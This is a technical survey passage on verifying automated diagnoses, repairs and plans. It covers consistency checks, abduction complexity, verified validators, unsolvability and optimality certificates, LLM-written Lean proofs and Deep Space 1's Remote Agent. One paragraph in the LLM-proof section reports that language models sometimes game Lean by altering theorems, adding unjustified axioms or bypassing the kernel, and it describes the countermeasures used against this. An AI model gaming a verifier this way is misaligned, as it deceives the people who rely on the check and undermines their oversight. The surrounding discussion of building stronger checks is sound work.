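**No unnecessary fault.** A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller set of its faults is also a diagnosis. Feldman and colleagues prove that in a weak-fault model, minimality can be checked by removing one fault at a time. The checker marks each faulty component as healthy in turn, leaving the others faulty, and tests consistency. If every change leads to a contradiction, the diagnosis is minimal. For three faults this takes four solver calls, including one for the diagnosis itself.

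Finding a minimal diagnosis isn't much harder than checking one. A generator can start by assuming every component is broken, then try marking each one as healthy in turn. For 1,000 components, this takes about 1,000 solver calls. Checking takes far fewer calls, but both numbers are modest.

The one-at-a-time test can fail in strong-fault models. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with two inverters connected in a row, where a faulty inverter passes its input through unchanged. If the output of the pair equals the input, either both inverters are healthy or both are faulty. If the diagnosis is that both are faulty, marking just one as healthy gives a contradiction, so the test would wrongly report that both faults are necessary. A sound checker has to use the solver to check whether any smaller set of the faults is consistent.

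Deciding whether a diagnosis with at most *k* faults exists is NP-hard. A generator can find the smallest such *k* by binary search, which takes about seven of these yes-or-no questions for 100 components. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (Bertossi and Salimi, 2015) proves a matching hardness result: for one class of models, finding a diagnosis with the fewest faults is at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a logarithmic number of NP questions.

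A checker needs two solver calls, one to confirm that the proposed diagnosis is consistent and one to confirm that no diagnosis has fewer faults. This is only a small reduction from seven calls, and the second call has to solve a coNP problem. For a five-fault diagnosis of 100 components, it must exclude 4,087,976 assignments with fewer faults, although a good solver doesn't try them individually. As with plan length, the second call is unnecessary if the requirement is a fixed limit, such as "at most five faults", instead of the minimum.

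**Easier models.** A program can quickly check a Horn model for contradictions by applying its rules until nothing new follows. Each rule either derives a single fact from other facts or forbids some combination of facts. An example of the first kind is "if valve A is healthy and open and the tank holds fuel, then fuel is at the engine". Feldman and colleagues report that with Horn rules, deciding whether a minimal diagnosis exists is in P for weak-fault models but NP-hard for strong-fault models. Deciding whether another diagnosis exists beyond those already found is NP-hard for both.

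Darwiche found another easy case, in which the connections between components contain no loops, even when the direction of the signals is ignored. A program can then compute a compact description of all the diagnoses and extract those with the fewest faults, both in linear time, so finding the answer takes about as long as checking it. The subtractor does have loops, because *y* and *p* both feed gates 1, 3 and 7. More observations also make the problem easier, so adding sensors may help more than a better algorithm.

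### Explanations that imply the observation

A consistent diagnosis only has to allow what happened. A stricter specification can require that the assumed faults imply what happened, a form of inference called abduction. Given a set of rules KB, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation *M*, an explanation *E* is a choice of hypotheses that satisfies two conditions:

1. KB ∧ *E* is satisfiable.
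2. *M* is true in every state that satisfies KB ∧ *E*.

In a weak-fault model of the valves, "A is faulty" is consistent with the missing thrust but doesn't imply it, since a faulty valve might still open. If the model includes the fault "stuck closed", then A being stuck closed and B being closed together imply that no fuel reaches the engine, and so there is no thrust. Requiring a diagnosis to imply the observations rules out diagnoses that don't explain them, but several can remain. Here, a dead engine also implies the missing thrust.

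It also makes checking harder. Internal values are enough to confirm the first condition, but the second covers every possible state. Checking an explanation is complete for Dᴾ, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question, and finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The survey *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) credits both results to Eiter and Gottlob. They also proved that deciding whether a given hypothesis appears in every explanation is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Checking that a particular part must be faulty is therefore harder than checking any single explanation in which it is faulty. *Compilability of Abduction* proves that checking an explanation remains just as hard when a program may process part of the problem beforehand.

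If the rules are Horn rules, a program can test both conditions in polynomial time, but finding an explanation is still NP-complete, according to *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011).

Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025), in *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction*, studied how much search these problems need. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. For some models in the hardest class they found faster methods, including one that takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, and they believe these are the first to beat exhaustive search on any Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. For Horn rules they proved that, if a common conjecture about satisfiability is true, no method can always finish in fewer than about 1.26ⁿ steps. With 150 variables, that is roughly 10¹⁵ steps in the worst case, whereas a checker only has to apply the rules.

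| Requirement | Checking a proposed answer | Finding an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the observation | NP-complete, or in P with internal values | Immediate in weak-fault models, NP-complete in strong-fault models |
| No unnecessary fault (weak-fault model) | One solver call, plus one per fault | About one solver call per component |
| Fewest faults | Two solver calls | A logarithmic number of solver calls |
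| Implies the observation | Dᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Implies the observation (Horn rules) | in P | NP-complete |

The last row most closely matches classical planning with short plans. In the other rows, the checker either needs extra evidence from the generator or has to run a solver similar to the generator's.

### A fast generator and what a checker can confirm

SAFARI, the program that Feldman and colleagues built, gives up guaranteed minimality for speed. It works as follows:

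1. Use a SAT solver to find a random diagnosis, which usually contains many unnecessary faults.
2. Pick a faulty component at random and mark it as healthy.
3. If the result is still consistent, keep the change. Otherwise undo it and count a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a set number of failures in a row, then store the diagnosis and start again from a new random one.

In one example, all three inputs of the subtractor are 1 and both outputs are 0, so both outputs are wrong. The first run starts with gates 1, 3, 6 and 7 marked as faulty. It clears gate 6, then fails twice and stores gates 1, 3 and 7. The second run ends with gates 1 and 7, which is a minimal diagnosis. The two runs take 11 solver calls, while testing every assignment would take 128.

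The number of failures allowed before the program stops strongly affects whether it finds a minimal diagnosis. Suppose a weak-fault model has 100 components and a single minimal diagnosis, which contains one fault, and the program starts by assuming that every component is broken. If it stops at its first failure, it reaches the minimal diagnosis only if it tries removing the one necessary fault last, which has a probability of 1%. If it stops only after failures on two different components, it always succeeds, because only one component can cause a failure. Diagnoses with more faults require a higher limit. A limit equal to the number of components guarantees a minimal diagnosis in any weak-fault model, but Feldman and colleagues consider that too slow for systems with thousands of components.

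On benchmark circuits, SAFARI was several orders of magnitude faster than two well-known exact algorithms at finding diagnoses with multiple faults. The exact algorithms took exponentially longer as faults were added, while SAFARI's search effort appeared not to depend on the number of faults.

A separate checker could recover some of the guarantees that SAFARI gives up. One solver call confirms that an output is consistent. For the stored diagnosis of gates 1, 3 and 7, three more calls would show that gate 3 is unnecessary, and the checker could then return the smaller diagnosis instead of rejecting the output. The checker would need a harder query to confirm that no diagnosis has fewer faults, and another to confirm that SAFARI hasn't missed any minimal diagnoses. On this last point, SAFARI itself guarantees only that the probability of finding them all approaches 1 as the number of restarts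 grows.

The checker should not rely only on the quick test that SAFARI runs before calling a full solver. When all but one of the options in a statement are false, the test infers that the remaining one is true, and it makes no other inferences. If this leads to a contradiction, the assignment is certainly not a diagnosis. But the test can miss contradictions, so a checker that used it alone could accept an assignment that is not a diagnosis.

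### A repair has to work under every remaining diagnosis

A repair is a plan from an uncertain starting state, and the diagnosis determines which states are possible. *Self-healing as a combination of consistency checks and conformant planning problems* (Grastien, 2015) defines a valid repair as one that reaches the goal from every state that fits the model and the observations.

To show what this requires, we add to the fuel system a backup engine fed by the same two valves. The controller has opened valve A and fired the main engine, but there is no thrust. We assume that a faulty valve is stuck closed and a faulty engine is dead. The table gives the results of three possible repairs.

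| What has failed | Open B, fire main engine | Fire backup engine | Open B, fire backup engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve A | Thrust | No thrust | Thrust |
| Main engine | No thrust | Thrust | Thrust |
| Valve A and main engine | No thrust | No thrust | Thrust |
| Valves A and B | No thrust | No thrust | No thrust |

Suppose the diagnosis tool reports that A is stuck and the repair tool proposes opening B and firing the main engine. A checker that starts from this diagnosis alone will accept the repair, but the repair will not work if the main engine has failed instead. Both tools passed their checks, but the diagnosis was only one of several that fit the observation. A checker that considers both single faults would accept only "open B, fire backup engine".

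The checker can't consider every consistent diagnosis. In the last row of the table, both valves are stuck and none of the repairs works. With a weak-fault model, no repair could ever pass, because "everything is broken" is always consistent. The designer has to exclude some diagnoses, and Grastien suggests using probabilities or ignoring failures that are not part of any minimal diagnosis. The guarantee then covers only the remaining cases, for instance "this repair works if at most one part has failed".

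Even a restricted set of diagnoses can be far too large to list. Grastien's method avoids listing it by having a planner and a checker take turns:

1. The planner finds the cheapest repair that works for a small sample of possible states, which is empty at first.
2. The checker asks a SAT solver for a possible state in which this repair fails.
3. If the solver finds one, the method adds it to the sample and returns to step 1. If there is none, the repair is valid.

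In Grastien's example, a group of machines must all be off, but nobody knows which ones are on. Thirty machines have over a billion possible states. But if the sample contains the state in which all of them are on, the planner will propose pressing every stop button, which also works for every other state.

Grastien tested the method on a simulated network of 20 components with eight states each, which gives about 10¹⁸ combinations. It was roughly 100 times faster than a program that first computed the whole set of possible states, and it solved more of the 100 test problems within ten minutes. Most solutions needed one sampled state, and none needed more than three. He cautions that judging the method properly would take more benchmarks.

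The checker's rejections are easier to verify than its acceptances. When it rejects a repair, it returns a state in which the repair fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the repair from that state. When it accepts a repair, it relies on the solver's report that no such state exists, so a fault in the solver could produce a false acceptance. The method also assumes that the system does not change on its own during the repair, that nothing else breaks, and that each action has one known effect.

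### Testing before repairing

Opening B and firing the backup engine works for either single fault, but if B is a single-use pyro valve, opening it may be wasteful. If a pressure sensor sits between the valves and the engines, the controller can read it first and open B only if needed. Pressure means A is open and the main engine has failed, so the controller should fire the backup engine. No pressure means A is stuck closed, so the controller should open B and fire the main engine. To check this branching repair, a validator runs each branch from the states that fit its sensor reading. The sensor can fail too, so the model has to include it as another component.

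A test is worth running only if its result could change the repair. If the same repair works for two faults, the system doesn't need to tell them apart. This is one reason to judge a system's ability to diagnose itself and its ability to repair itself together, as Cordier, Pencolé and colleagues recommend in *Characterizing and checking self-healability*.

Hwang and Won (2026) quantify this choice in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*. In their experiment, the broken part is the controller's model, a rule that predicts whether a device will accept a given setting, and a repair is a corrected rule. They simulated 24 devices with two stages each and had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, propose a rule that fitted six observations of each stage. Many other rules also fitted. For one device, there were 20 consistent rules for the first stage and nine for the second.

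The controller could commit to the language model's rule, or it could keep all the consistent rules and give half of the probability to the language model's choice and spread the other half evenly over the full set. It could also buy tests, or use a backup that always works but costs 8 units. In a case that Hwang and Won describe in detail, the backup was the best choice without a test. A test for 1 unit had a 27.8% chance of a positive result, which would reduce the expected cost to 3.41. The expected gain from testing was therefore

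8 − (0.278 × 3.41 + 0.722 × 8) − 1 ≈ 0.28 units.

The controller ran the test, the result was positive, and the total cost was 4.25 units instead of 8. But a controller that gave all the consistent rules equal probability chose the right action without a test, for a total cost of 3.25 units.

The overall results were also mixed. Without any tests, keeping the alternative rules in play cost 2.14% less than committing to the language model's rule. Tests helped when their cost was low, but the benefit could disappear when the controller first had to incur the cost of getting the device through its first stage. Over repeated tasks, giving every consistent rule equal probability and learning from ordinary operation cost less than favouring the language model's rule, even when the controller that favoured it could also run tests. These effects are small and come from simulated devices, and a subset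 of the devices accounts for most of the savings. Still, they suggest that a repair that passes a consistency check deserves little extra trust just because a capable generator chose it.

A repair can also test the diagnosis. In an example from *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, an agent finds a faulty component and repairs it, but the component still doesn't switch on. The component was broken, but the diagnosis was wrong because it left out an earlier power surge that had caused the failure. The paper's diagnostic procedure therefore records each repair, observes the system again, and looks for a new diagnosis if the symptom remains.

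## Checkers backed by machine-checked proofs and certificates

A bug in a checker can cause a false acceptance even if the specification and domain model are correct. The usual defence is to keep the checker small enough for someone to understand in full. That is realistic for the four-step validator for classical plans, but much less so when actions take time and overlap.

Most planning competitions use VAL, a validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. It handles timed plans as well as classical ones. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) point out that VAL is hard to inspect for bugs because the rules for timed plans are complicated and VAL implements them in C++, a low-level language.

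The rules can also be ambiguous. PDDL, the language planning researchers usually use for domain models, lets a modeller declare that an object belongs to either of two types. People have interpreted this feature in several ways, so one validator could accept a plan that another rejects, even if neither has a bug.

### How to check a timed plan

Each entry in a timed plan consists of an action, a start time and a duration. An action can have conditions that must hold when it starts, when it ends, or throughout.

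Suppose that opening valve A takes two seconds and fuel reaches the engine at the end of them. Firing takes five seconds and needs fuel at the engine at the start and throughout. Closing A takes one second, after which the fuel is cut off. A planner proposes the following:

| Action | Start (s) | End (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | 0 | 2 |
| Fire | 3 | 8 |
| Close A | 6 | 7 |

A validator that ignored durations would accept the plan "open A, fire, close A", even though the fuel stops one second before the burn ends.

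To catch such errors, Abdulaziz and Koller's definition splits every action into two instantaneous events, its start and its end, each with its own preconditions and effects. A separate condition, called an invariant, must hold in between. Let *t*₀, *t*₁, … be the times at which something starts or ends, and let *M*ᵢ be the state just before *t*ᵢ. A plan is valid if the last state satisfies the goal and four conditions hold at every *t*ᵢ:

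1. *M*ᵢ satisfies the preconditions of every event at *t*ᵢ.
2. *M*ᵢ satisfies the invariant of every action in progress just before *t*ᵢ.
3. No two events at *t*ᵢ interfere with each other.
4. The next state is *M*ᵢ without the facts that the events delete and with the facts that they add.

Two events interfere if one adds or deletes a fact that appears in the other's preconditions, or if one adds a fact that the other deletes. If interfering events could happen at the same time, the result could depend on which took effect first. For example, if the engine fired at exactly two seconds, it would need the fuel that arrives at that moment. Under the definition, this plan is invalid, but any later start is allowed, however small the gap.

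The validator turns a timed plan into a list of instantaneous events that it can process much like a classical plan. The list contains the start and end of each action and, between each pair of neighbouring times, a check with no effects for every action in progress. In the example, the checks for "fire" fall at 4.5, 6.5 and 7.5 seconds. The validator goes through the list in order, testing for interference and unmet preconditions and updating the state. The check at 7.5 seconds fails because there is no fuel at the engine, so the validator rejects the plan.

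### A validator with a machine-checked proof

Abdulaziz and Koller wrote both the definition and the validator in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. The user supplies the main steps of a proof, and the prover fills in the details down to the axioms. Every inference must pass a check by Isabelle's small kernel, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can make a correct proof fail but can't make Isabelle accept a false theorem.

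The main theorem states that the validator returns "valid Plan" if and only if the plan is valid under the definition, so the validator is sound and complete with respect to that definition.

The proof links a top-level definition of a valid plan to an efficient checking algorithm in several steps. The definition doesn't describe any procedure, because a person has to read it and judge whether it is right. Abdulaziz and Koller proved that it is equivalent to a more procedural definition, close to the one that Fox and Long published for PDDL in 2003. They then proved that their algorithm implements this second definition, and finally replaced the algorithm's mathematical sets with efficient data structures and generated executable code.

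They compared their verified validator with VAL on domains from the 2014 planning competition, using plans from two existing planners. The two validators agreed on every plan, which is some evidence that VAL is correct too. However, plans from working planners are probably mostly valid, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how VAL handles invalid ones. The verified validator was consistently slower but never took more than a second, even though it calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

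VAL also has a setting for the minimum gap between events that interfere. Fox and Long had argued that some numerical tolerance was unavoidable. If the user sets the gap too large, VAL rejects valid plans. With a setting of 0.01 seconds, it would reject a plan that fires the engine 0.001 seconds after the valve has opened, even though the formal definition allows it. Real hardware may well need such a margin, but it is better to write it into the domain model, where it is visible and can differ between devices.

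Users still have to trust some parts of the verified validator. Nobody has proved that its parser, which reads the PDDL files, produces the right internal description. If the parser dropped a precondition, the validator would check the plan against the wrong problem. Abdulaziz and Koller kept the parser short and readable for this reason. Users also rely on Isabelle's kernel, the code generator, the compiler and the hardware. Some alternatives require more trust. One earlier approach translates the problem and the plan into a temporal logic formula and passes it to a solver, so users have to trust both the translator and the solver.

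### Program checking and certifying algorithms

A validator can check a plan by running it, but many other answers come without evidence that they are correct. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a general approach called program checking, in which the checker tests a program's answer by calling the same program again on inputs that the checker chooses. The checker must accept if the program is correct on all inputs, and must detect a fault with high probability if the answer is wrong.

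Their best-known example concerns networks, such as two wiring diagrams. The program has to decide whether the diagrams have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the parts of one would produce the other. If the program claims that they differ, the checker does the following:

1. Pick one of the two diagrams at random and shuffle its labels.
2. Ask the program whether the shuffled diagram has the same structure as the first diagram.
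3. Report a fault if the answer doesn't match the diagram picked in step 1. Otherwise repeat.

If the diagrams differ in structure, a correct program gives the answer that matches the checker's pick every time. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program can only guess. It then has a one in two chance of passing each round and less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds in a row.

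This check needs no evidence from the program, but it has to run the program many times, and researchers know such checks only for certain problems. Certifying algorithms avoid the repeated runs by supplying a certificate with each answer. Suppose an engineer wants to connect each device to one of two power supplies so that no two linked devices share a supply. If this is possible, the assignment itself is the certificate. If it isn't, the program can output a ring containing an odd number of linked devices. The supplies would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of devices, so the checker only has to confirm the links and count the devices.

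A rejected certificate also reveals that the program has a bug and identifies an input that triggers it. A wrong answer is accepted only if the checker also has a fault that hides the program's mistake.

### Certificates that no plan exists

Before such certificates existed for planning, users had to trust a planner's report of failure "blindly", as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) put it in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*. Their certificates describe a set of states *S* with three properties:

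1. The initial state is in *S*.
2. No goal state is in *S*.
3. Any action that can run in a state in *S* leads to a state that is also in *S*.

Every plan starts in *S* and can't leave it, so no plan can reach the goal, which is outside *S*. The certificate describes *S* with a formula instead of listing its states. Suppose a system has 200 valves and an empty tank. The formula "the tank is empty, there is no fuel at the engine, and there is no thrust" covers 2²⁰⁰ combinations of valve positions, but the checker only has to check 201 actions. None of the 200 valves can open, because opening one requires fuel in the tank, and the engine can't fire without fuel.

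Every unsolvable problem has a set like this, because the set of states reachable from the start always qualifies. But that set may have no short description, and a complicated formula can make the third property hard to check. The certificates therefore use restricted kinds of formula, such as Horn formulas, for which the check is fast.

In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), the same researchers modified an existing planner to emit certificates and wrote a separate program to check them. They found the extra work for the planner tolerable and the checking practical. The certificates work with a range of planning methods, so one checker can check certificates from many planners. Users don't need to trust the planner's heuristics, which may be very complicated.

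### Certificates that a plan is the cheapest

To certify that a plan is optimal, a planner needs evidence that no plan has a lower cost. In *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (2025), Dold, Helmert and colleagues use a validator to confirm that the plan works and add up its cost, and a certificate to prove that every plan has at least that cost.

Extending the closed set from the previous section can prove such a lower bound. Suppose each action costs one unit and the plan is "open A, fire", which costs two in total. The certificate could contain two statements: if there is fuel at the engine, the cost so far is at least one, and if there is thrust, the cost so far is at least two. Both are true at the start, when there is neither fuel at the engine nor thrust. Opening a valve adds one unit, so the statement about fuel remains true. Firing requires fuel, so the cost is already at least one,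 and firing raises it to at least two. Therefore, no sequence of actions can produce thrust for less than two units.

Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, developed the first general certificates that a plan is optimal. One of their two methods proves optimality by proving that a related problem has no solution. The other extends the proof rules that they and their colleagues had used for unsolvability. Both are sound and complete. Verification added noticeable overhead but remained feasible. The checker accepted every certificate, so the tested planners had found optimal plans for the problems in the experiments, though other problems could still trigger bugs.

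*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes the certification of optimal plans as still in its infancy. Dold and colleagues built their certificates from reasoning steps about linear inequalities over 0-1 variables, so they could use VeriPB, an established checker for such steps, instead of writing a new one. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, formalises the paper's theory. Language models wrote the proofs in this entry, with a person steering the earlier parts and intervening little in the rest.

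### What a certificate can cost when actions take time

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, extended certificates of unsolvability to timed plans. Changing existing planners for timed problems to emit short certificates would have meant extensive changes to heavily optimised programs, so they took a different route:

1. A program fills in the action templates with specific objects.
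2. A verified translator turns the planning problem into a network of timed automata. These are diagrams of locations and transitions with clocks that measure elapsed time. There is one automaton for each action and one for the problem as a whole.
3. TChecker, an existing search program, looks for a way to reach the goal location. If it finds none, it outputs a certificate that covers everything the network can reach.
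4. A verified checker tests the certificate.

The theorem that connects these steps states that if a valid plan exists, the network can reach its goal location. So if the certificate proves that the network can't reach it, no plan exists. But the network may also be able to reach its goal when no valid plan exists, because the translation tests numerical conditions only at the start and end of each action. In that case, the system can't certify that the problem is unsolvable.

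Users don't have to trust TChecker, because the verified checker would reject a wrong certificate. They do have to trust the program that fills in the templates, as well as the parser, the compiler and the other foundations of the verified plan validator. The guarantee also requires that numerical quantities are whole numbers and that no action overlaps with another copy of itself.

Wang and Abdulaziz tested the system on 397 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per problem. It certified 75 as unsolvable. Among programs whose results are not verified, the model checker nuXmv proved 146 unsolvable, one version of the planner TAMER proved 112, and the model checker UPPAAL proved 66. Of the 75 certified problems, 68 came from a single domain, in which robots with limited batteries carry pallets. In a harder version of that domain, where the robots have more battery power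 relative to the amount that moving uses, the system certified none of the 128 problems.

The table gives times for some of the problems. "Search" is the time TChecker took to explore the network, and "total" also includes the time to produce and check the certificate.

| Problem | Certificate size | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchCellar 2 | under 1 MB | 0.02 s | 0.29 s |
| MatchCellar 3 | under 1 MB | 0.03 s | 0.55 s |
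| MatchCellar 4 | 835 MB | 140 s | 427 s |
| SYNC 1_3 | 2 MB | 0.18 s | 1.66 s |
| SYNC 1_4 | 49 MB | 7.5 s | 34.1 s |
| SYNC 1_5 | none | over 30 min | over 30 min |

In MatchCellar, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, one fuse at a time. The second problem has three fuses, which take two seconds each to mend, and one match, which burns for five seconds. A person can see that this is impossible, because the match lasts long enough to mend only two fuses. The search doesn't use this counting argument. It also can't treat the fuses as interchangeable, so it explores many equivalent orders of mending them. The size of a certificate therefore depends heavily on the kind of argument it can express, as well as on how hard the problem is.

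For the largest MatchCellar certificate, the search took only about a third of the total time. The check didn't save any work here, but it removed the need to trust the search program. Seven minutes may be acceptable before a mission, but not for a controller that has to respond to an engine failure.

A different search method reduced that certificate to 242 MB and finished SYNC 1_5, but the verified checker doesn't support this method's certificates. Supporting them would require new proofs, and the existing ones are already long. Wang and Abdulaziz count about 43,000 lines for their system, compared with about 6,500 for the verified validator for timed plans and about 3,000 for a classical one. Language models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that deal with numerical quantities. The kernel checks these lines as strictly as human-written ones, but people still have to confirm that the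 definitions and the final theorem express what they intended.

Verifying the whole search program instead would rule out crashes as well as wrong answers. Wang and Abdulaziz consider this most likely infeasible for a program as fast as the best unverified ones, because those programs rely on so many optimisations.

### Proving a plan-generating program correct once

For some domains, a short program can produce a plan for every problem. A proof that this program is correct would show in advance that all its plans are correct. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote both the programs and the proofs.

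One of their domains is called Spanner. A man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each can be used only once. The strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. The language model implements such a strategy in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. It must then prove a theorem of this form:

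For every initial state *s* and goal *g* that satisfy the validity constraints, each action in the plan solve(*s*, *g*) can run in turn, and the final state satisfies *g*.

A person supplies the validity constraints, which define the problems the program has to solve. For Spanner, these include having at least as many spanners as nuts and a path with no loops. The person also supplies facts that remain true throughout, such as that every nut is either loose or tight, and the language model proves that no action can make them false.

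Before attempting the proof, the system runs the program on six small problems and checks the plans with VAL. If the program or the proof fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. For the harder domains, the model first outlines the proof as a list of smaller claims, then proves and corrects them one at a time.

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended result. They may change the theorem or the meaning of its terms, add an unjustified axiom, or bypass the kernel. Stein and colleagues therefore check that the theorem is worded exactly as required, reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, and allow only the standard axioms. They also rebuild the complete file from scratch and run it through a separate checker.

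The system proved its programs correct for 12 of 13 domains. Seven needed at most four attempts at the whole proof, and the other five needed 11 to 45 exchanges with the language model. Total time ranged from 9 to 54 minutes per domain, while writing the programs alone took at most about five minutes.

These results show that language models can now write substantial proofs about planning programs. They are weaker evidence that the method would work on a new domain. The language model received strategies from earlier work, and people had already proved the earlier programs correct by hand in all but one of the domains. Stein and colleagues also left out one domain where language models struggle to find a strategy and two where it was not straightforward to specify which problems are solvable.

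Unlike a validator, such a proof guarantees a valid plan for every problem that meets the constraints. But the proof takes much longer than validating a plan, and a change to the domain's actions may require a new one. The proof also depends on the Python program that translates PDDL into Lean. Stein and colleagues argue on paper that this translation preserves the meaning of the domain, but Lean doesn't check that argument.

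Even with the proof, the system still needs a check during use. If someone removes a spanner, leaving fewer spanners than nuts, the theorem no longer applies. The system can test the constraints before running the program or validate the resulting plan.

Validation also lets an operator use a program that has no proof. In the thirteenth domain, Transport, the language model never completed a proof, but the program solved every problem in the easy and medium test sets of a 2023 planning competition. An operator could check each of its plans with a validator and fall back on an ordinary planner whenever a plan fails.

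## The record of spacecraft, aircraft and cars

Proofs and certificates guarantee that an answer is right for a given model. A vehicle's safety also depends on whether the model fits the hardware and whether the software carries out the plan correctly. Spacecraft have a long record of using automatic planners, although engineers on the ground did much of the checking. Aircraft and cars often have only a fraction of a second for a check, so their checkers usually test whether a safe way out still exists, which is simpler than checking a whole plan.

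### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent, the software that commanded the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, had three main parts. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe them as follows:

- The planner took goals and the spacecraft's expected state, and produced a plan of timed activities that could overlap.
- The executive broke each activity down into commands, sent them to the flight software and monitored their progress.
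- Livingstone, the diagnosis program, inferred the state of each component and recommended recoveries.

Bernard, Gamble and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report* that Livingstone's consistency check let it infer states that no sensor measured directly.

All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software went through a separate program, which could cut the connection and shut Remote Agent down. A single command from either the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection could trigger this. According to Nayak and colleagues, this arrangement did much to convince the mission's managers that they could easily take back control.

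### Which checks ran on the ground and which on board

During ground tests, a separate program checked each plan that the planner produced. In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith describe deriving the program's specification from the planner's model, which contained over 200 constraints on the timing of activities. One constraint required every idle period of the ion engine to fall directly between two periods of thrust. A translator turned this into database queries, including one that checked whether a period of thrust started exactly when each idle period ended. The program loaded each plan into the database, ran all the queries and listed the activities that satisfied or broke each constraint. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the program checked thousands of test cases.

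The reports also showed which constraints a plan had exercised. A plan without idle periods satisfies the idle-period constraint automatically, so passing that check doesn't show how the planner handles idle periods.

These checks came from the planner's own model, so they couldn't reveal a wrong or missing rule. Smith partly remedied this by running handwritten database queries on the plans. The planner's language couldn't express some rules directly, so the modellers had split each of them into several simpler constraints. A single query could often express the original rule, so it could expose a mistake in the splitting.

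The checker could also be wrong. Real errors in plans were so rare that when the checker reported many at once, Feather assumed he had misunderstood the planner's notation. It was harder to notice when the checker accepted a faulty plan. To find such cases, he planted errors in correct plans and compared the checker's results with the planner's record of the constraints it had applied.

| Check | Where it ran | What it tested |
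|---|---|---|
| Plan checker | Ground tests | Whether plans obeyed the planner's constraints |
| Flight-rule checks and engineers' reviews | Ground tests | Whether the commands sent in normal scenarios were proper |
| The executive's monitoring, with Livingstone | On board | Whether commands had the expected results |
| Fault protection | On board | Whether the spacecraft had a fault that required a protective response |

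Feather and Smith describe the plan checker only as a testing tool, so it seems no independent validator examined the plans the spacecraft made in flight. A two-minute check would have added little to the 50 to 90 minutes planning took, though it might have taken much longer on the spacecraft's 20 MHz processor.

A plan validator also cannot help when the planner finds no plan. Late in the tests, the planner began to run out of time. The original test cases had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The test cases covered every pair of parameter values, but one failure depended on three values together: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation images, and the length of a turn.

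The team then worked out by hand 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests around them. The tests revealed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared procedures for that case.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control on 17 May. It made a plan, replanned after a simulated failure of the camera's switch, took navigation images and started the ion engine. The next morning, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off when expected. The spacecraft was healthy, but the plan had stopped advancing.

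The fault was in the executive, which ran several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. Its code lacked a critical section, a block that only one thread can enter at a time. If two threads acted in an unlucky order, each waited for an event from the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

No check of the plan could have caught this, because the plan was valid and the fault was in the code that carried it out.

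A check on the execution could have detected the deadlock, though only after it had happened. For example, a separate timer could have compared the clock with the plan's deadlines and raised an alarm when the command to stop the engine was overdue. Such a timer should run outside the executive, so that a frozen thread can't stop it too. The ground team made a similar check by watching the telemetry.

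Preventing the deadlock would have required a check of the executive's code. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reports that engineers had examined the executive before the flight with SPIN, a program that searches the possible orders in which threads can act. They found several similar bugs, but the one that caused the deadlock remained.

Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe monitors that look for suspicious patterns in how threads interact, even in runs where nothing goes wrong. Such a monitor might have found the fault during one of the successful ground runs. They also report a test of the K9 planetary rover's plan-execution software. For each plan, a monitor derived the properties a correct execution should have and compared them with what the software did. It found a flaw in how the software interpreted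 plans that also caused trouble in field tests before engineers fixed it.

SPIN can also search for bad plans before a mission depends on the planner. Smith, Holzmann and colleagues used it to establish that a planner's possible plans have certain desirable properties (*Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, 2005). However, Chien warns that a complete search is intractable for many space applications.

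The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, they approved a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested overnight. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes three simulated failures on 21 May. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor, rather than the device it measured, had failed, and detected a thruster that was stuck off. The team had chosen these faults in advance, so the results are weaker evidence of how Livingstone would handle a fault that its model didn't include.

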